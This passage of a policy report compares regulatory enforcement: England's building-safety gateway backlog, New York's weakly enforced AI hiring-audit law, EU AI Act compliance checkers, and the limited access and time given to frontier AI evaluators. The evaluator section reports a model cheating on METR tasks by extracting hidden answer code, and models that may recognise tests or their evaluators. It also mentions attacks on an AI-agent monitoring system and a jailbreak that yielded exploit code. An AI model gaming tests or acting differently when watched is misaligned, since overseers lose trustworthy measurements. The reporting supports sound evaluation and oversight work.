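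The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator and ended developers' choice of inspector for "higher-risk" buildings, mainly blocks of flats that have at least seven storeys or are at least 18 metres tall. Developers now need the regulator's approval before they start building (gateway two) and again before anyone moves in (gateway three). The regulator has inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers assess applications together, so the decision no longer depends on one surveyor like Hoban.

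Since 2024 all building inspectors in England, public or private, have had to register with the regulator. Those who work without supervision must first pass a competence assessment that determines which types of building they may work on. The assessment addresses a failure at Grenfell, where the manager did not know that Hoban had never handled this kind of project.

Developers can still choose a private inspector for lower buildings. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do this work. In 2025 the government appointed that panel, chaired by Hackitt.

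### The new regulator's queue

The regulator is supposed to decide gateway two applications within 12 weeks for new buildings and eight weeks for work on existing ones. In summer 2025, the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals continue to rise reports BSR* (2026). Many applications lacked essential information, and the regulator had to assemble teams from a small pool of specialists, many of whom worked for other organisations.

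In December 2025 a House of Lords committee called these delays "unacceptable" because residents were waiting for repairs to dangerous cladding, according to Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025). The committee also warned that the government might miss its target of 1.5 million new homes by 2029. It did not want to return to the old system, and its chair called the regulator's creation "necessary and welcome", according to City AM's *Building Safety Regulator delays ‘unacceptable’, say peers*.

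The government had already changed the regulator's leadership in mid-2025 and announced more than 100 new posts. That August, the regulator set up an Innovation Unit to handle applications for new buildings. It also began sending applications to engineering firms in batches and made more use of "approval with requirements", which lets a project go ahead provided the developer supplies certain details later. In early 2026 the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate body. A House of Commons committee had spent 12 minutes on the regulations for that move, according to a speech in Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025).

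Approvals then became faster and more common. By August 2026 the median time for new buildings had fallen to 22 weeks, and the approval rate had risen from 39 to 91 percent in a year. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives these figures for the 12 weeks to November 1:

| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
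| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks | 183 |
| Repairs to existing buildings, such as replacing cladding | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks | 292 |
| Internal refurbishments | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks | 1,116 |
| Health service buildings | 21 | 86% | 20 weeks | Not given |

The backlog of applications kept growing even as the regulator made decisions faster. On May 1 it had 1,367 open applications of all types, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026). Six months later, it had 1,591 in just the three categories with published figures. Most of these were for internal refurbishments, for which the regulator had received 470 new applications in 12 weeks and decided 218.

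For new buildings, the backlog mostly moved from the old process to the new one. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026) shows 91 cases under the old process in October 2025 and 29 by late January. By the end of March only two remained, but the Innovation Unit's caseload had grown from 27 to 117, according to later figures from the regulator (2026). The total, including a small group of transitional cases, had fallen only from 152 to 146. By November it was 183, partly because developers had rushed to apply before a new levy on housebuilding took effect in October.

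Ending the choice of inspector had sent all these applications to one office, which could neither turn work away nor hire experienced fire engineers quickly. In Lipsky's theory, this kind of overload leads to shortcuts. The published measures could encourage them too. The median decision time covers only decided applications, so it falls when staff choose new, simple cases and rises when they clear old, difficult ones. The regulator said that resolving older repair applications was keeping its median for repairs at 32 weeks, while those submitted in 2026 took 22 to 26 weeks. It deserves credit for clearing the old cases, but a manager under pressure to improve the figures would have a reason to leave them.

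Approval with requirements also carries a risk seen at Grenfell, where Hoban's condition failed because nobody recorded it or obtained the evidence it called for. The regulator has a formal process for tracking its requirements, and at gateway three it can refuse to let residents move in. But by November 2026, no new building that had passed gateway two had reached its final assessment at gateway three, so that power was still untested for new buildings.

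None of these figures proves that the regulator has become less careful. Developers may have learned to submit better applications, and the regulator reports that well-prepared ones move about 50 percent faster. Lighter scrutiny would also raise the approval rate, however, and the published data are not enough to separate the two explanations. The regulator plans to publish enforcement figures, but these will depend on how hard it looks for violations. A better test would be to have engineers reassess a random sample of applications from before and after the changes, without knowing the original decisions.

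## What happened when AI rules were enforced in New York City and Europe

State auditors in New York took cases that an agency had already reviewed under an AI rule and judged them a second time, a check that nobody has yet done for England's new building approvals. The rule, New York City's Local Law 144, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. It does not address catastrophic risk, but it has the longest record because it was the first law anywhere to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial AI products. The evidence from Europe mostly shows how people and software interpret the AI Act, because officials have had little time to enforce it.

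### What a bias audit calculates

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 5, 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper.

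The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool decides who goes through to the next stage, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who got through. The auditor then compares each rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool lets through 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. That is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which American regulators generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of possible discrimination.

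Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool gives women a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Some tools give applicants a score instead of a pass or fail. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss differences in who gets selected. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median even though nearly everyone who gets an interview is a man.

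### What employers and auditors decide for themselves

An employer first has to decide whether the law applies to its software. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), slides for auditors, explains that a covered tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

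Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. One ranks applicants by score alone, so it needs an audit. The other tells recruiters to give the score no more weight than work experience, so it may conclude it doesn't need an audit. Nobody outside the company can check whether its recruiters follow that instruction.

Employers that do need an audit choose their own auditor, and the auditor also has choices to make. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits that combined data in ways readers could not untangle, or used "test data" in place of the employer's own hiring records. Many also lacked information about applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. In the example above, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool let 10 of them through. If all 50 were women, the women's true ratio would be 0.67. If all were men, it would be 1. An auditor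 who leaves these 50 people out would report 0.8 in either case.

### Searching for published audits

Several groups of researchers have tried to find out what employers did with this freedom. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found that 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Some of these employers had put the documents where a job seeker would struggle to find them.

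The researchers could not tell how many of the employers without a posted audit, more than 90 percent of the total, were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use this kind of software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". A regulator that relies on public documents faces the same difficulty, because it cannot distinguish the companies that most need investigating from those with nothing to report.

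The reports that were found looked reassuring. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the 13 distinct reports in that study contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96 percent were above 0.8. About 20 percent had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. These figures are weak evidence about hiring software in general, because an employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool or reconsider whether the law covers it, and in either case readers never see the ratio.

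*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Auditors said they had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors. Interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and some worried that the law's loose wording would let a dishonest firm pick whichever data made a tool look fair. Groves and colleagues also traced part of the problem to lobbying, which had narrowed the definition of a covered tool before enforcement began. The interviews help explain how such problems arise, but they don't measure how many audits were affected.

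Gerchick and colleagues made the most complete collection of audit reports. Between July 2023 and early November 2024, they spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. New York City keeps no public register, so they looked through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Employers often posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers had to drop one report from the study because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

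They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while more than 98 percent of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Those percentages are not directly comparable, since much of that software would not meet the law's definition and some of the companies may hire nobody in New York. The finding about missing data is more troubling, because it concerns employers that had tried to comply. Many of the audited tools could have breached the four-fifths rule, depending on the sex and race of the applicants for whom this information was missing.

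### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

The potential violations that the state auditors found concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The department declined to investigate all of the potential violations fully, so nobody has established how many were real. As with the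 extra citations in King County, a higher count could reflect better detection or a stricter reading of the rule.

The department's methods make missed violations the more likely explanation. It had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office, DLA Piper reports. DCWP had testified to the City Council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence". An official who reads an audit without technical help can see whether it includes a table of impact ratios but may not notice that the data behind the table are unsuitable, the same difficulty Hoban had with the fire tests at Grenfell.

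The department took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore checked only employers that had already taken some step to comply. These were the easiest to review, and choosing them fits Lipsky's account of how frontline workers select cases. The department could also have looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, as the state auditors did.

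For everyone else, the department waited for complaints and received few. State auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, to report problems with hiring software. Three quarters of the test calls never reached the department. The hotline sent callers to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools.

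Even a working hotline would probably have produced few complaints. Rejected applicants seldom know whether software or a person turned them down, and an employer that has decided the law doesn't apply won't have told them. Yet DCWP cited the small number of complaints when it told the Council it would keep to an "education-first approach". In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have been unlikely to see any with a hotline that lost most of the test complaints.

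The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt report that the department refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The reforms should therefore improve how the department handles the cases it receives, but do much less about employers that nobody reports.

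### A bigger department in 2026

The department has since changed considerably. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm expects the department to scrutinise algorithmic decisions, among other things, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In an October speech, Levine described an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

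In May, City Council member Julie Won proposed an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) describes it as a single place for complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and city services. That would address the misrouted calls, though applicants would still need to know that software had assessed them.

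The expansion could test the prediction, drawn from Lipsky, that extra staff will process more cases without examining each one more closely. The department also has other priorities for those staff, including hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. State auditors could check the result by repeating their comparison on a new sample of bias audits that the department has reviewed. If the department still finds one problem where the auditors find 17, the new resources will not have made its reviews more thorough.

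### What applies in Europe

The EU AI Act also covers hiring software, and classes tools that rank job applicants as "high-risk". Its rules take effect in stages. Bans on certain uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models followed that August. The Act's timetable set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot.

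The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on that date as well, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were still unfinished in May 2026. No regulator could enforce the high-risk requirements when researchers carried out the European studies described here.

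### Four engineers and 87 requirements

Schnitzer and colleagues wanted to know how much of the law on high-risk AI deals with dangers particular to AI. They split Articles 9 to 15 into single obligations and removed permissions, introductory phrases and duties of public bodies, which left 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted these into three kinds.

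The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) to more than two people:

| Kind of duty | Requirements | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with a danger specific to AI, such as biased training data | 27 | 0.61 |
| Running a process, such as a risk management system | 40 | 0.66 |
| Producing or disclosing a document | 20 | 0.73 |

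Kappa for the whole sorting task was 0.69, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. Kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across the categories. At least one rater saw an AI-specific danger in 44 of the requirements, but only 27 ended up in that category.

These figures probably overstate how much raters would usually agree. All four worked at the same institution and had similar training. Before the main exercise, they practised on 21 of the requirements, discussed their differences and revised the instructions until they agreed well enough. Those 21 were also included in the final count of 87. Two lawyers and two engineers from different organisations would presumably have agreed less without any practice.

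The task was also easier than enforcement, because the raters only had to say what kind of duty a sentence imposed, whereas an official has to decide whether a company has fulfilled it. People can agree that a sentence requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and still disagree about whether 94 percent is appropriate.

More than two thirds of the requirements concern processes and documents, so an inspector who spends most of a visit on paperwork may be following the Act rather than avoiding harder work. The raters also agreed most about documents and least about dangers specific to AI. If officials also find it easy to agree about documents, they will have another reason to base their findings on them.

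### Two assessors and thirty scores

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports a small test that comes closer to what an enforcer does. Two assessors separately scored 15 security controls, such as automatic vulnerability scans and limits on how often users can query a system, in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. They scored each control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Their instructions defined the levels and listed the files that counted as evidence.

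The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60 percent) and were within one level of each other in 29. Cohen's kappa was 0.41. It rises to 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much partial credit the calculation gives for near misses.

In half of the 18 matches, both assessors found no sign of a control. In the 21 cases where at least one of them saw some sign, they gave the same score nine times. The shared zeros inflate raw agreement, as they did for the two compliance officers' 100 events.

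Many of the disagreements arose where a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone had followed it. For instance, one assessor gave KServe's vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2. An enforcer reading a frontier developer's safety framework will often have to make the same judgement. The researchers used the lower score in doubtful cases, a rule that gives a company a reason to produce better evidence.

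Software then used the scores to calculate how feasible various attacks on each project were. The researchers proved that the software always gives a result and that a stronger control never makes an attack look easier. These proofs make the calculation reliable, but they don't show whether KServe's scanning deserved a 0 or a 2. The public files also covered only 15 of the 62 controls in the full scheme. Much of the evidence for the others, such as records of emergency exercises, is internal, so an outside assessor would depend on the company to supply it.

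### Software that interprets the Act

Small companies without a legal department can use free online checkers to find out what the AI Act requires of them. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, selected 12 checkers from an initial 45. One came from the European Commission, and the others came from businesses, universities, non-profit organisations and an individual developer. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

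The researchers wrote six scenarios covering different parts of the Act:

- software that reads employees' emotions, which the Act bans
- a tool for screening job applications, which is high-risk
- a shop's chatbot
- a general-purpose model offered to other companies
- a spam filter
- a model used only for research, which falls outside the Act

They put all six through the eight checkers that work by questionnaire, which produced 48 reports, and examined the other four separately.

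Most of the checkers could sort systems into categories but gave much less guidance on what to do next. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on which uses are banned and which are high-risk. Only four or five covered any given article on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Four of the eight questionnaires did not establish whether the user was the system's maker or its customer, although the Act gives makers and customers different duties.

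Some checkers also misstated the law. The TÜV Risk Navigator told anyone who ticked "real-time biometric identification" that their system was banned. The ban concerns police use in public places, so a private company with a lawful system had to give a false answer to continue. The chatbot EU AI Act Insight GPT wrongly classed one system as banned when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classed it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, it corrected its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected, but it might also change a correct answer if a user objected.

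None of the 12 tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent with each other, so a company could change its answers until it got a convenient result and then keep the report as apparent proof that it had checked.

On average, 65 percent of the sentences in the reports contained a word such as "may" or "if", and the figure for the Commission's own checker was 83 percent. Some caution is right when the answer depends on facts the software doesn't have, but Tao and colleagues found that the reports often failed to say which fact was missing or how it would change the result. Of 220 sentences containing words like "must" or "should", 168 gave the reader no instruction to act on.

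The study gives no error rate because the researchers did not work out the legally correct answer to every question. Two of them coded the checkers' features and settled differences by discussion, without measuring how often they had disagreed. The examples still show that a compliance officer's conclusion may depend on which free tool the company used. Bovens and Zouridis described a similar shift of discretion to system designers, but the designers of these tools mostly work outside government, and no authority has to approve their reading of the law.

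### Enforcers' shortcuts and faults in the law

Better enforcement would not have solved all of New York's problems, since several come from the law itself:

| Problem | Main cause | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| An employer can keep using a tool with a very low impact ratio | The law sets no minimum | A minimum ratio, or a duty to explain or fix a low one |
| Silence can mean compliance, evasion or a different reading of the law | Coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives a score | A duty to file a statement that no covered tool is in use, with reasons |
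| Old audits disappear | The law requires no archive | A public register |
| Auditors can leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown | The rules permit it, and the employer chooses the auditor | A required range of possible ratios |
| The city found one problem where the state found at least 17 | Staff did not use their workbook or consult specialists | Second reviews of a random sample |
| Complaints did not reach the department | The hotline misdirected callers | Regular test calls |

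The first four failures would have remained even if the department had followed its procedures perfectly. It might have found all 17 potential violations and still known nothing about the employers that had published no audit. Overworked officials are therefore not to blame for the whole result, though the weakness of the law doesn't excuse the last two failures.

The New York record supports the prediction that enforcers will check documents more than practice. The department read summaries of audits and apparently did not test the software or ask to see it working. It also missed faults in the documents, which was not part of the prediction. State auditors worked largely from documents too, so their count of 17 is probably lower than what a back-check using employers' hiring data would find.

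The evidence is weaker for the prediction that each organisation will develop its own reading of vague clauses. City and state officials reached very different conclusions about the same companies, auditors disagreed about what an independent auditor was, and online checkers differed on what a ban covered. But a proper test would give identical cases to several people in each organisation, and nobody has done that. The difference between the city and the state may have come from effort and expertise more than from interpretation.

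The impact ratio also fits the theory's prediction about standard tests. Every auditor who compares scores with the median will miss the same differences among the top few applicants, and a second auditor using the same formula will confirm the result. None of these studies tests whether cooperative companies get milder treatment. An "education-first" policy might encourage milder treatment, but researchers would need to compare how the department treated different employers to find out.

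Laws on frontier AI avoid one of Local Law 144's main weaknesses because they define which companies they cover largely by computing power and revenue. A developer cannot escape California's SB 53 by telling its staff to give a model's output less weight. A year without incident reports is still ambiguous, however, because it may mean only that the developer's compliance officers never judged the danger to have "materially increased".

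## The working conditions of evaluators, red-teamers and compliance staff at frontier developers

New York's bias auditors had to rely on employers for hiring data, but outside evaluators of frontier models depend on the developer for almost everything, including permission to start, how much time they get and often what they may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these arrangements as of January 2026. Many of its contributors work for evaluation organisations, so they know these conditions first-hand but would also benefit from wider access.

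### Access by invitation

A few specialised organisations do most of this work. Among the non-profits, METR measures how much AI agents can do unaided, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. The main government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has only a few hundred full-time staff, with 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff.

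Developers mostly take part in outside evaluations by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. The survey's contributors knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must arrange external evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators.

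Most evaluators get what specialists call black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers. They may also have to work with strict limits on the number of queries, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and a model that the developer changes partway through. The deepest arrangements that Brundage and colleagues knew of added the model's written reasoning, a version with fewer safeguards, some internal documents and one staff interview. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks interviews matter most. An auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask gets no further than one with nothing, he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

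At least one evaluator has gained deeper access since that survey. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the raw written reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Earlier that year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

Evaluators may still be unable to test the product that customers will use. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards. It also said that outside red-teamers in its own campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity attempts to misuse it for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not check that version. Hoban had a similar problem at Grenfell, where the drawings he received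 showed zinc panels after the designers had switched to aluminium.

### Days instead of weeks

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research, with human spot checks. These are the main entries for 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Documented time |
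|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
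| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close. METR received it 20 working days before release but spent three weeks on the evaluation. Many developers disclose no testing period at all, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

An evaluator with only three days can run an existing test suite but can hardly design a new one. Apollo Research got early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, less than two weeks before release. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. An evaluator under more pressure to deliver something could have run its old tests and reported the scores, the kind of coping shortcut Lipsky described.

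This supports the earlier suspicion that an evaluator with only one model to test can still be short of time. But the disclosed periods don't show what the evaluators missed. Finding that out would require a longer second evaluation of the same model versions.

### Contracts and the right to publish

Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each developer. Regulators and the public rarely see the terms, including those that govern publication.

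METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that its conclusions had not changed as a result. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

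Other agreements give the developer less control. For a wider report on the risks from AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which pieces of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. Readers of two finished reports cannot tell that the evaluators worked under different restrictions unless the evaluators explain this.

Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. But even an evaluator who accepts no payment needs access to the next model, which the developer can refuse. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead evaluators to soften their findings. In Gujarat, auditors were paid from a central pool instead of by the plants they audited, and the plants had to let them in. A similar pool for AI evaluators would still leave them dependent on developers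 for access. It is unknown how often evaluators soften their findings, because only the parties to the contract see the first draft.

### How red teams differ

Two teams may start with different ideas of what an attacker would try, score the results differently and stop at different points. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators often leave unstated what a model must do to pass. Results also depend heavily on the testers' skill, and the worst behaviour a team finds shows only that the model is at least that dangerous.

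METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one scoring decision can matter. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
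|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Two competent teams could therefore have published figures more than twentyfold apart from the same test runs. METR considered none of the three reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, the company under evaluation, supplied those scores.

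A persistent tester will also make a model look worse than a hurried tester will, and the score won't show the difference in effort. Anthropic's alignment researchers acknowledge that one model may appear to fail more often than another partly because they did not find the version of a test most likely to make the other model fail.

These examples do not measure inter-rater reliability, because none of them had several teams judge the same model independently with equal time and access. National AI institutes have tested models jointly, but one aim of their network is to coordinate methods, and teams that agree on a method beforehand should differ less than teams working alone. A closer equivalent of King County's paired inspections would give several teams identical copies of a model and the same number of days, then compare their findings one by one before the teams discussed them.

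### Models that may recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When Apollo Research examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception came partly from recognising the tests (Fortune, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute now studies this problem directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also examined how well the models could distinguish tests from real use.

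The tester's identity may also affect test results. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the non-profit lab Transluce gave Claude models identical tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and ordinary people. With the well-known AI researchers, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. These average effects are small, but the effect for one Anthropic researcher was 5 points. The team then compared that researcher's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models. With the researcher, 22 reported lower confidence, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

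The tasks were not safety evaluations, and Claude refused borderline requests about equally often for well-known AI researchers and ordinary users, so these results don't show that the models were hiding something dangerous. The harder problem is that evaluators would not detect the effect by reading the models' written reasoning, because the newest Claude and GPT models rarely mentioned the user's identity there.

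A back-check can prove less about an AI model if the model can recognise its evaluators. In Gujarat, the college staff and the auditors measured the same chimneys, so a gap between their readings was evidence against the auditor. If two well-known safety organisations agree about a model, it may have recognised both and changed its behaviour. Unlike food inspectors, though, evaluators can rerun an identical copy of the model under a different name and see whether its answers change.

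A fall in bad behaviour by AI models is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Pressure from Washington

Evaluators can agree on what a model did and still disagree about how serious it was. In June 2026, such a disagreement led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

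On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House cancelled its signing hours beforehand, reportedly after technology leaders telephoned to object. The final order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

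Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

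The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding minor and said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Before release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

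In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and argued that the jailbreak only got past this safety margin. All eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had information that it did not share.

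The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that an evaluator could not easily turn into a test.

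Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and it has since begun drafting one with other companies. Without a scale, Anthropic could call the finding minor while the government treated it as grounds for withdrawing a product, and outsiders had no common standard for judging either decision. If Anthropic is right that the government had given it only verbal evidence, the government's action also skipped most of the steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

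On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a wider release about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls makes the voluntary programme compulsory in practice. It also notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models. OpenAI's smoother treatment would fit the prediction that cooperative companies get milder decisions, but the two companies' models and safeguards also differed.

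The administration reportedly completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covers. As long as the rule and the test are both secret, nobody outside the government can check whether officials apply them consistently. CAISI's staff also work for the department that imposed the controls, so an evaluator who thought the controls unjustified would be disagreeing with their employer.

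### Compliance staff and what counts as compliance

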